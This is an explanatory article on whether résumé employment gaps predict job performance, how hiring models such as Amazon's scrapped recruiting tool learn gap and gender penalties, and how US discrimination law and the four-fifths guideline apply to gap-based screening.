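The sum runs over all the characteristics, and a smaller distance means more relevant experience. Software also sorted applicants' stated reasons for leaving earlier jobs into categories. The table shows how some predictors related to four outcomes.

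| Predictor | Students' test-score gains | Expert observation | Student evaluations | Rate of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of experience | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Left jobs to avoid bad ones | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.14 | 1.06 |
| Left jobs for better ones | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Left jobs involuntarily | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Length of stay in past jobs | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
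| Average employment gap | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the first three columns of figures, a positive number means better performance. In the last, a number below 1 means teachers left more slowly. Longer gaps went with slightly better results on all four outcomes, though the figures show almost no effect. The researchers don't state the units of each predictor, so we can't use the table to rank them exactly, but it shows no sign that gaps predicted worse teaching or earlier departure. Involuntary job loss, a common cause of gaps, also predicted little.

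A screener should not treat short stays in past jobs the same way as gaps. A University of Minnesota summary reports that applicants with shorter tenures tended to perform worse and leave sooner. But in a separate analysis of more than 100,000 applicants, mentioned by Business Insider, Evolv found that the number of short jobs made virtually no difference to how long people stayed. The kind of work may explain the disagreement.

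The choice of outcome also affects whom a model recommends. When Sajjadiani and colleagues selected applicants by their predicted effect on test scores, the recommended teachers did better than the others on every measure. When they selected for retention, the recommended teachers stayed about 3.5 years longer but got lower ratings from expert observers and students.

In their figures, 0.22 standard deviations of teacher effectiveness correspond to 0.044 standard deviations of student scores. If Greek teachers vary as much, the Greek result implies that a year out lowers teacher effectiveness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a substantial average loss, but teachers differ so much that the gap is a weak predictor of any one teacher's effectiveness. If effectiveness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen teacher with the extra year out would outperform a randomly chosen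 teacher without it 43% of the time.

The Greek and Minneapolis results need not conflict, because skills that fade during a gap may recover with practice. The Greek teachers generally came to the classroom from a waiting list, while the Minneapolis measure averaged gaps across an applicant's work history, including gaps that may have ended years earlier.

### What a gap adds to better evidence

Even if gaps predict performance somewhat, they may add little to what an employer can learn directly. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants would do well in the job and 200 would not. A year-long gap appears on the résumés of 10% of those who would do well and 15% of those who would not.

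The employer then gives everyone a work sample, a short task taken from the job. Of those who would do well in the job, 80% pass, and of those who would not, 30% pass. The example assumes these rates are the same for people with and without a gap.

| Applicants | Would do well | Would not | Chance of doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Without a gap | 720 | 170 | 81% |
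| With a gap, passed the work sample | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Without a gap, passed the work sample | 576 | 51 | 92% |

The last column is the number who would do well divided by everyone in the row, for example 80 / (80 + 30) = 73%. Before the work sample, a gap lowers the chance of doing well by about eight percentage points. Among those who pass the work sample, the difference is about four points, roughly half as large. If gaps matter mainly because skills fade, and the work sample tests those skills, the remaining difference would be even smaller.

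Rejecting everyone with a gap would remove 110 people, 80 of whom would have done well, and would raise the success rate among the remaining applicants from 80% to 81%. Selecting only those who pass the work sample would raise it to 91%, but would turn away 160 people who would have done well. The work sample is still far more informative than the gap. An applicant with a gap who passes has an 88% chance of doing well, compared with 55% for an applicant without a gap who fails.

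Work samples vary in quality, but there is evidence that they can help predict how well someone will do a job. In *Improving Selection of Job Applicants* (2019), a Labor and Employment Relations Association conference session on hiring teachers, Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues found that written assessments, interviews and sample lessons strongly predicted job performance in Washington, DC. In Los Angeles, Bruno and Strunk found that applicants' results in a new screening system predicted their later contribution to student achievement, their evaluations and their attendance, but not whether they stayed.

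### When time away matters for the job

Some jobs have requirements that time away can affect. A nurse or a lorry driver, for example, may need a current licence, which can lapse if the holder doesn't renew it. An employer should check the licence itself rather than judge by the gap, because someone can keep a licence current through three years at home or let it lapse while working continuously in an office.

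Where a job requires recent practice, the relevant period is the time since the applicant last did that kind of work, which may differ from the length of any gap. Suppose the payroll job Pruitt wants requires payroll work within the past three years. She left her hospital payroll job three and a half years ago, so she would fall short unless her bookkeeping job includes some payroll. A colleague who left the hospital in the same month to manage a shop would also fall short, despite having no gap. Sajjadiani and colleagues similarly accounted for recency by weighting each past job by how long ago the applicant had left it and how long they had held it.

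Time away can do more harm than the Greek study estimated when tools change quickly. The teachers in that study used the same curriculum and technology throughout, so the estimates don't include the effect of knowledge becoming obsolete. Pruitt may need to learn a new payroll program or new tax rules, but so may someone who spent those years at a firm with an old system. An employer can ask both which program they know, and should weigh the answer by how long the new one takes to learn.

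## How models learn to mark gaps down, and the Amazon case

A screening model can penalize gaps even if nobody designed it to. The penalty can come from the training label, missing information about rejected applicants, features that overlap with the gap, misread dates, or the wording of a résumé. The evidence for these causes varies in strength, and little of it concerns gaps directly.

| Route | Evidence that it affects models | Evidence for gaps |
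|---|---|---|
| Labels that record recruiters' choices | Mathematical proof and a simulation | Plausible, because recruiters penalize long gaps |
| Outcomes missing for rejected applicants | Theory and one company's hiring records | Unclear, because the effect can go either way |
| Features that contain the gap | Demonstrated | Demonstrated in a model of job seniority, not of hiring |
| Misread dates | Experiments on badly extracted résumés | Plausible |
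| Text similarity | Differences between men's and women's résumés | Plausible |
| Associations in language models | Hard to trace from a score back to a text | Plausible, though models' stated opinions favour people with gaps |

### Labels that record recruiters' choices

Most commercial hiring models learn from the outcomes of past applications, according to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), although vendors seldom publish the details. One common training label is the recruiter's decision whether to interview, which is practical because every past applicant has one. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes a model that uses the text of a résumé and some details of the job to predict whether the applicant got a callback.

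Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 200 of whom had been out of work for about two years. Recruiters called back 14 of those 200 (7%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%), roughly the difference the audit studies found. A model that predicts callbacks accurately will score people with the gap at 7% and everyone else at 10%. Making the model more accurate makes it reproduce the recruiters' penalty more closely.

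Ranking can then make the penalty much larger. If a similar group of 1,000 applies next year and the employer interviews the 94 with the highest scores, none of those interviewed will have a gap. The recruiters were inconsistent enough to call back 14 people with gaps, but the ranking selects none. Real applicants also differ in other ways, so a ranking would rarely exclude everyone with a gap, but a small difference in scores can still decide whether someone near the cut-off gets an interview.

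Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved the general point. In their model, decision-makers hold one group to a different standard, and an algorithm trained to predict their decisions becomes less favourable to that group as their bias against it grows. A simulation using records of police searches in New York gave the same result. Neither the proof nor the simulation concerns résumé gaps, but the proof would apply to applicants with gaps if recruiters treat them more harshly than their records warrant.

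### Outcomes that exist only for people who were hired

An employer could avoid copying recruiters by training the model on job performance instead, but it has performance data only for the people it hired. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied received 88,666 applications for business and data jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. It interviewed about 5% of the applicants and hired 0.6%, so nobody knows how the rest would have performed.

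The developer's handling of the missing outcomes can reverse the result. In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 applicants with a gap and 100 without, and half of each group would do well in the job. It hires 40 people without a gap, and 24 of them do well. It is stricter with applicants who have a gap, hiring only the 10 who impress it most on the phone, and 7 of them do well. The data contain no record of the calls.

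| What the model predicts | Estimate without a gap | Estimate with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person was hired | 40% | 10% |
| Whether the person was hired and did well, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 24% | 7% |
| Whether the person did well, using only those hired | 60% | 70% |

The true figure is 50% for both groups. Counting rejected applicants as failures produces a gap penalty even though the label appears to measure performance. Li and colleagues call this approach common, so buyers of a screener have reason to ask what the vendor did with applicants who were never interviewed or hired.

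A model trained only on the people hired favours applicants with gaps, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. Because the employer held applicants with gaps to a higher standard, the few it hired were unusually good, and the model wrongly credits the gap. This could also help explain why Evolv's call-centre agents with long gaps performed as well as their colleagues.

Bias reversal depends on recruiters knowing something useful that is missing from the data, like the telephone calls in the example. Recruiters may often lack such knowledge. At the company in Li and colleagues' study, chance determined which recruiter read an application, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The applicants selected by strict recruiters had no better outcomes than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict recruiters weren't spotting hidden quality.

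The researchers trained a conventional model on interviewed applicants only, to predict whom the company would hire. Black and Hispanic applicants, who had a thin record in the data, made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview but only 4.2% of the model's choices. The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the people the model selected, compared with 10% of those the recruiters selected. The model was trained on managers' hiring decisions, so any bias in those decisions could also have affected the result. A model may also select fewer people with gaps where an employer has hired few of them, but the study's results concern race and ethnicity.

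A six-month filter makes the shortage of data worse. If an employer has for years rejected everyone with a gap longer than six months, its records have no data on how such people perform in the job. A model trained on those records has to extrapolate from people with short gaps or none. If it ranks people with long gaps low, they still don't get hired, and the next version has no more data about them.

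#### When inconsistent recruiters help

Models trained on biased decisions do not always preserve the bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, showed that inconsistent recruiters can accidentally supply the missing evidence about the kinds of applicants they usually reject. When a recruiter occasionally accepts one, the data then include how that person did.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one with a gap and one without. Sixty percent of the applicants with gaps would pass the interview, compared with 40% of the others. The data record only who passed, so anyone the recruiter didn't choose counts as a failure.

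If the recruiter picks the applicant with a gap in 30 of 100 cases, the data contain 18 passes for applicants with gaps (60% of 30) and 28 for the others (40% of 70), so a model will rank people without gaps higher. If the recruiter is less consistent and picks the applicant with a gap 45 times, there are 27 passes for applicants with gaps and 22 for the others, so the model will rank people with gaps higher. But if both groups were equally strong, the model would rank people without gaps higher whenever the recruiter chose them more than half the time. Inconsistency can therefore help a group that is clearly better than recruiters think, but it helps less when the group is only as good as everyone else.

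Cowgill then tested an algorithm at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The algorithm predicted who would pass the company's interviews, and it overrode the recruiters in a random selection of cases. The people it chose against the recruiters' judgment were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those both would have chosen. Many were unconventional candidates, including people with no previous work experience or from less prestigious colleges. The published results don't report separately on people with gaps, but they are good evidence that a model trained on past hiring doesn't have to penalize them.

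#### Retention as a label

Some employers train models to predict how long people will stay. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups who face more harassment or discrimination at work may leave sooner, and that a model trained on length of stay can then penalize later applicants from those groups. The same could happen to people who leave because an employer refuses them shorter hours to look after a relative. Many of them will have gaps, which the model would treat as a sign that an applicant is likely to quit. This is only a possibility, and in the Minneapolis teaching data, people with longer gaps tended to stay slightly longer.

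### Features that contain the gap

Research on promotion provides the clearest demonstration that a model can give gaps a negative weight. In *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors*, Wright, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2021) collected about 636,000 public résumés posted in August 2017. They trained one model for each of 16 sectors to predict whether a person's latest job title was senior, such as "manager", "director" or "head". The features included the number of jobs, total time worked, education, word choice, the seniority of the previous job and the longest gap in months.

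The longest gap had a negative weight in all 16 sectors, ranging from −0.016 in law and public safety to −0.131 in manufacturing. In four sectors, the weight was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Total time worked had a positive weight in every sector, and it was larger in size than the weight on the gap everywhere except marketing, where the two were equal.

These weights are modest. If the researchers put the features on a common scale, as is usual in this kind of regression, a gap one standard deviation longer lowers the odds of a senior title in manufacturing by about 12%, which would reduce a 24% chance to about 22%. Buzzwords such as "team player" and "synergy" had a weight of +0.291 in the same sector, so they raised the prediction more than twice as much as a long gap lowered it.

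A company that used such a model to choose managers would penalize applicants with gaps. But the models were trained to predict job seniority, so the study doesn't show how recruiters or hiring software treat gaps. It also doesn't show that gaps cause slower promotion, since people may take a less senior job after a gap for shorter hours. The models also predicted seniority poorly. In law and public safety, the model was right 81.1% of the time, while guessing "not senior" for everyone was right 81.0%.

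Many models have no feature called "gap" but have several that carry the same information. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) used German employment records to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year. Its 157 features included time since the last job, total time unemployed and the average length of past jobs. The study was about supporting job seekers rather than hiring, but a developer could calculate similar figures from a résumé.

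One gap can affect several parts of a résumé, as Joanne Pruitt's shows. The table compares her with an invented colleague who left the hospital in the same month but started at the building firm immediately.

| Feature | Pruitt | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap | 24 months | 0 months |
| Months worked in the last three years | 17 | 36 |
| Total months worked | 105 | 129 |
| Length of current job | 17 months | 41 months |
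| Average length of a job | 52.5 months | 64.5 months |
| Months since starting the first job | 129 | 129 |
| Months since last employed | 0 | 0 |

The gap changes five of the seven figures. Time since last employed does not count against Pruitt, but a feature that totals recent months of work will count against her until July 2028, three years after she went back to work.

Some of these features, such as total experience, also have legitimate uses, but a model that uses several of them can penalize the same two-year gap more than once.

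### Misread dates

A screener can also penalize a gap that never existed. Subtracting the end date of one job from the start date of the next is reliable only for people who hold one job at a time. Suppose a payroll clerk worked at a hospital from 2014 to 2024, taught an evening class from 2016 to 2018 and joined a new employer in 2024. A program that sorts the jobs by starting date will subtract 2018 from 2024 and report a six-year gap. To avoid this, the program should merge overlapping jobs before it calculates gaps.

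The subtraction also misses a current gap, because there is no next job. A parser could also misread date formats, taking "Sept 23" as a day in September instead of September 2023, or failing to recognize that "to date" means the job is ongoing. Even a sound model may give the wrong score when it receives these incorrect figures.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) provides evidence that such errors can change decisions. Chen and Xiao created candidate profiles at several levels of competence and turned each into résumés that differed in wording, layout, polish and the quality of the extracted text. An automatic check removed any version that altered the candidate's qualifications. Across six setups with openly available language models, those that were good at identifying stronger candidates did not always make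 stable decisions when the presentation changed. The experiment supports a general concern about badly extracted text, though a phantom gap changes the apparent facts as well as the presentation.

Missing information can have a similar effect. Fabris and colleagues note that job platforms have more complete profiles of frequent users, and that people with incomplete profiles can rank lower as a result. If someone fills in a profile in a hurry and leaves out an old job, the software may treat that period as a gap.

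### Conventional wording and conventional careers

Some text-similarity rankers compare a résumé with those of people the employer has already hired, rather than with the job advertisement. This is more likely to harm people with unusual careers. If none of an employer's payroll staff has written "full-time carer" on a résumé, those words make Pruitt's résumé less similar to theirs, even though they have nothing to do with payroll.

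There is good evidence that résumé wording differs between groups in the same occupation. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) compared men's and women's résumés in the United States. Among software developers, "requirements" and "tests" were more common on women's résumés, and "embedded" and "hardware" on men's, probably because men and women tend to work in different branches of the field.

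The researchers also measured how closely people's descriptions of their work matched standard descriptions of each occupation. The method ranked the correct occupation higher for men than for women in computing and mathematics, and the reverse in office and administrative work. A ranker based on similar comparisons could therefore favour either sex, depending on the job. A gap should usually lower the similarity, but the size of that effect in a real ranker is unknown.

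#### What language models may absorb

The career advice and recruiters' writing in a language model's training text may affect a score through the comments the model writes first. If a prompt asks the model to list concerns about Pruitt before scoring her, the model is likely to include "two-year employment gap" because it is similar to what people write in such lists. That concern then becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the score, which could lower the score.

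However, Guey and colleagues found that all ten language models they tested favoured the claim that candidates with gaps perform as well as others. This could be because developers train most models further after they have learned from raw text, often to give balanced and considerate answers. A model that endorses equal treatment when asked directly may still score résumés with gaps lower. Only tests on résumés can show whether it does, and the results may vary with the prompt.

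### The Amazon case

Amazon built the best-known hiring model that learned an unwanted preference. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Reuters report of 10 October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. Those who explained why the project ended spoke anonymously.

In 2014, a team at Amazon's engineering centre in Edinburgh began building hiring software that could search the web for promising candidates. The team grew to about a dozen people. Its experimental tool rated candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

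Amazon had received the training résumés over ten years, and most came from men. By 2015, the company had realized that the system wasn't treating men and women equally for software development and other technical jobs. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing common programming languages. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

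Amazon edited the programs to treat those particular terms neutrally, but according to the sources, the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates" and declined to discuss the technical problems. The sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but had never relied on them alone. One source said the company still used a much reduced version for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

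#### What the case leaves open

Dastin's report shows that a model can find stand-ins for sex in the text of a résumé. It never mentions employment gaps. It is reasonable to infer that a model could also pick up signs of a gap, such as "career break" or "returning to work", but the Amazon case is not evidence that one did.

The report also doesn't say what label the models learned to predict. It says the models looked for patterns in résumés submitted to the company, which could mean résumés in general or those of people Amazon later hired. Later accounts are more specific. Minot and colleagues describe a system for finding applicants who resembled the company's idea of successful employees. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training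 data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Whether a shortage of women in the data produces a penalty depends on the label. Suppose "women's" appears on 100 of 1,000 past résumés, and the employer hired 5% of the people who used the word and 5% of the others. A model trained to predict hiring should not learn to mark the word down, however rare it is. But a model that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past employees may mark it down, because only one in ten of those employees used the word. Likewise, if recruiters ignored gaps in the past, a model trained on their decisions should largely ignore them too, but a model that scores similarity could still penalize gaps for being unusual.

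The report also doesn't establish how many points a woman lost or whether anyone missed a job because of the tool. Its most useful lesson for someone building a screener is that the attempted repair could neutralize only the terms the team had found, and each model used tens of thousands of others.

### Why deleting the gap feature is not enough

Deleting a feature removes its name from the model, but the other features may still contain the same information. For anyone who has held one job at a time, the total length of all gaps is:

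total gap = months since starting the first job − total months worked

For Pruitt, that is 129 − 105 = 24. A model that has the first two numbers as features doesn't need the third.

Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for each month worked and subtracts 0.5 for each month of a gap. Pruitt gets 0.2 × 105 − 0.5 × 24 = 9 points, and her colleague gets 0.2 × 129 = 25.8. Of the 16.8-point difference, 4.8 points come from Pruitt's shorter experience and 12 come from the gap penalty.

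The developer now deletes the gap feature and retrains the model on the same data. The algorithm can reach the same predictions by subtracting 0.5 points for each month since the first job began and adding 0.7 for each month worked. Pruitt still gets 0.7 × 105 − 0.5 × 129 = 9 points, and her colleague still gets 0.7 × 129 − 0.5 × 129 = 25.8.

When the remaining features give only a rough idea of the gap, some of the penalty survives. In a linear regression, each remaining weight changes as follows:

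new weight = old weight + (weight on the gap × change in the gap for each extra unit of the feature)

Suppose the best remaining clue is the number of months worked in the last three years, which previously had a weight of zero. If each extra month is associated with 0.6 fewer months of gap among otherwise similar applicants, its new weight is 0 + (−0.5 × −0.6) = 0.3. Pruitt has worked 19 fewer months than her colleague in that period, so she loses 5.7 points, nearly half the original penalty. A recent graduate who has been working for 17 months loses the same 5.7 points despite having no gap.

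Researchers have seen the same problem with protected traits. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* describes a study of a model that the Flemish public employment service used to predict long-term unemployment. The model contained no sensitive characteristics, but it included closely related features, such as language skills, and it wrongly classified migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than others. Rambachan and Roth add that if a model can reconstruct group membership perfectly from other features, removing group membership from the inputs changes nothing. If the reconstruction is only partial, the effect of removal depends on who shares those features, and it can even go in the opposite direction.

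Deleting every related feature would also remove useful information, such as total experience. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose one of several possible repairs, which removes the effects of proxies without banning all the features involved.

A model's weights are a poor guide to whether it penalizes gaps. A model with no gap feature can still penalize them, as Pruitt's unchanged score shows, and one with a negative weight on gaps may help people who have them if the recruiters it replaces were harsher. Cowgill found that a feature's weight often had the opposite sign from the algorithm's effect on applicants with that feature. To find out whether a screener penalizes Pruitt's gap, an employer has to change the dates on her résumé, run the whole file through the system again and compare the scores.

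## When a gap stands in for sex, disability or another protected trait

An employer can usually reject someone for a résumé gap legally, because neither US federal law nor EU law bans gap penalties in general. The rejection can be illegal if the gap stands in for a protected trait, such as sex or disability, or if a gap rule harms one protected group more than others without a good enough reason. A few places also protect people who are out of work when they apply.

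### Two meanings of proxy discrimination

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. Fabris and colleagues give names and spoken languages as examples, since both can reveal that an applicant comes from a migrant family. In the Amazon case, one proxy was the word "women's".

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination narrowly, as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the employer at least partly because it does so. This can happen without anyone intending it. If sex helps predict the training label and the model has no data on sex, training will put weight on other features that stand in for it.

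Suppose a hypothetical employer's old records cover 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same qualifications. Gaps appear on 30% of the women's résumés and 10% of the men's. Recruiters ignored the gaps but preferred men, interviewing 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

| Interviewed | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
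| Without a gap | 280 of 700 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 820 of 1,600 (51%) |

A model trained on these records without the applicants' sex can learn only from the last column. It will learn a gap penalty of about six percentage points, although a gap made no difference to the chances of either women or men. The penalty comes entirely from the recruiters' preference for men. The model also penalizes men with gaps, because most people with gaps are women.

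An auditor who knows the applicants' sex can test whether a gap is standing in for it by adding sex to the model. If the weight on the gap disappears, the gap was only standing in for sex. With real records, the weight would probably shrink but not disappear, because employers also penalize long current gaps in their own right.

The same problem can arise with disability. An employer who penalizes every gap because some come from illness is using the gap as a proxy for health, even under the narrow definition.

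Other writers use "proxy discrimination" more broadly, for any neutral rule that has an unequal effect on a protected group. Under this definition, a gap rule could count even if gaps predicted performance equally well for women and men, because more women have them. US lawyers call the unequal effect disparate impact, and EU lawyers call it indirect discrimination. Both systems allow an employer to justify the rule, so the outcome can depend on whether gaps predict anything relevant to the job.

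### Separating qualifications from proxies

A screener may score women lower because they have less experience on average, because it reacts to female first names, or for both reasons. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used path-specific analysis to measure these routes separately:

total effect of sex = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The effect through qualifications is the change in men's average score if they had women's education and experience and everything else stayed the same. The result can depend on whether the proxies have already changed, so the researchers calculate it with and without that change and average the two. They calculate the effect through proxies the same way, changing names and addresses instead of qualifications. The direct effect is whatever remains.

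This calculation requires data on each applicant's sex, qualifications and proxies, which real résumé datasets usually lack. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 fictitious résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that age, education, experience and other traits occur together roughly as they do among American workers. They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. Four language models scored the résumés as text, and four image-capable models scored them as images.

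The researchers analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait (sex or race). Qualifications and proxies both affected the scores in 53 of them. In six, the trait's direct effect and the combined effect of qualifications and proxies cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no disparity. A screener that favours women in general but penalizes gaps could pass an ordinary audit in this way.

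In 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, the analysis found a direct effect even though the résumé did not state the person's sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these traits from details such as names. But the analysis grouped some detailed variables into broader categories, so part of this direct effect could come from proxy information that the categories missed. The researchers have not yet tested the method on models with a known bias.

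#### Why a gap can be both

*PopResume* has no variable for gaps. It treats years of experience as a qualification, so it counts any points a woman loses for having worked less as a legitimate difference. An auditor who adds gaps to the analysis has to decide whether the score differences they cause are legitimate too.

Suppose a screener gives two points for each year of experience and subtracts six points for a gap of more than a year. In this invented example, men have nine years of experience on average and women have eight, and the gap rates are again 10% and 30%. Men's average lead has two parts:

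through experience: 2 × (9 − 8) = 2.0 points

through the gap: 6 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.2 points

An auditor who classes the gap as a qualification would attribute the whole 3.2-point lead to qualifications, while one who classes it as a proxy would attribute more than a third of the lead to a proxy. Mathematics can't be used to determine which classification is right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is a judgment about fairness and may differ between countries and jobs.

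A gap can also belong in both categories. Some of the six points may reflect faded skills, while the rest reflect the kinds of people who have gaps. If a payroll test showed that people with gaps had lost skills worth two points, an employer could defend those two points but not the other four. But an employer that has given everyone the test can use the results and ignore the gap.

### A penalty that passes the four-fifths guideline

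Auditors usually begin with a simpler measure, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under a 1978 US guideline, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is generally a sign of adverse impact. In a hypothetical example, equally qualified women and men apply for a job, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap. If 40% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one advance, the overall rate for women is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.

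| Effect of a gap | Women who advance | Men who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of advancing | 34% | 38% | 0.89 |
| Means rejection | 28% | 36% | 0.78 |

In the first row, a gap halves a person's chances, but the screener still passes because the ratio averages over all women, 70% of whom have no gap. The ratio also doesn't measure the effect on men with gaps, whose chances are also halved.

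The ratio for any size of penalty is:

impact ratio = (1 − 0.3p) ÷ (1 − 0.1p)

Here p is the proportion by which a gap reduces a person's chances, so p is 0.5 in the first row and 1 in the second. The ratio falls below 0.8 only when p is above about 0.91, so with these gap rates a screener could cut the chances of everyone with a gap by 90% and still meet the 0.8 threshold.

The four-fifths guideline is only a first check, and a smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is statistically significant. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the difference between selection rates of 34% and 38% falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. With 5,000 of each, the same difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a large employer could pass the four-fifths check and still face a strong statistical case.

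### US law on unequal effects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the law to rules that were neutral on their face. The employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance.

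Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

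This law does not cover gaps themselves, but it can cover a gap rule that excludes more women than men. A six-month filter is easy to identify as the practice at fault. To defend it, the employer would need evidence that gaps predict performance in that job, which the call-centre and teaching data suggest could be hard to find. The applicant could also propose a work sample as an alternative to the filter. A gap penalty in a learned model is harder to isolate, but the statute allows a court to treat a whole selection process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

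#### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had stopped bringing disparate-impact cases by June 2026, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*.

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Most rules about résumé gaps would pass that test, because an employer could plausibly worry that skills fade during a gap.

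The opinion's central argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department had to either risk liability for a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better or discard the results because of race. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC until 2025, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She points out that the law forbids only unjustified effects, so employers can keep job-related requirements when no less discriminatory alternative exists. She cites women whom a trucking company rejected over a test without evidence that it was related to the job, though many of them had already done that work successfully.

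Gap rules fit Burrows's argument better than the New Haven example does, because an employer can drop one for everybody without considering anyone's sex or race. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the same reasoning could extend to sex. An employer that drops a gap rule would be wise to record its evidence that the rule did not predict performance.

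The opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to have the EEOC's help.

The EEOC may soon stop supporting the four-fifths guideline, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that it and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to review that would withdraw its guidelines. National Law Review reports that the federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have issued one by early December. Withdrawal would not bind the other agencies.

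People whose gaps come from prison have also lost some favourable federal guidance. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Applicants can still bring a private claim against a rule on prison gaps if it excludes more applicants of one race and the employer cannot justify it.

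### Gaps that come from illness, childbirth or care

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives an applicant a more direct way to challenge selection criteria than Title VII does, because one person can bring a claim without showing a difference between groups. The ADA forbids criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a person with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This matters because employers generally cannot ask about disability before making a job offer, so they rarely have the data to calculate an impact ratio for disabled applicants.

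In May 2022, the EEOC issued guidance on hiring software that applied this rule to résumé gaps. Its example was a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap. If an applicant had stopped working to get medical treatment, the chatbot might screen that person out because of a disability. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statute has not changed.

The ADA can protect a person whose gap came from a disability, though it doesn't protect gaps as such. Employers that require applicants to explain their gaps also take a legal risk, because the question may draw out medical details they aren't allowed to request. A language model that speculates about the reason for a gap creates a similar risk. If it writes "possible health problem" and lowers the score, the applicant may have a claim even if the guess is wrong, because the ADA also covers people whom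 an employer wrongly regards as disabled.

Joanne Pruitt has no disability, but the ADA also forbids employers from rejecting someone because of a relative's known disability. She might have a claim if her résumé mentioned her father's stroke and an employer rejected her because it assumed she would keep missing work to look after him. She probably wouldn't have one if the employer rejected her only because it disliked two-year gaps.

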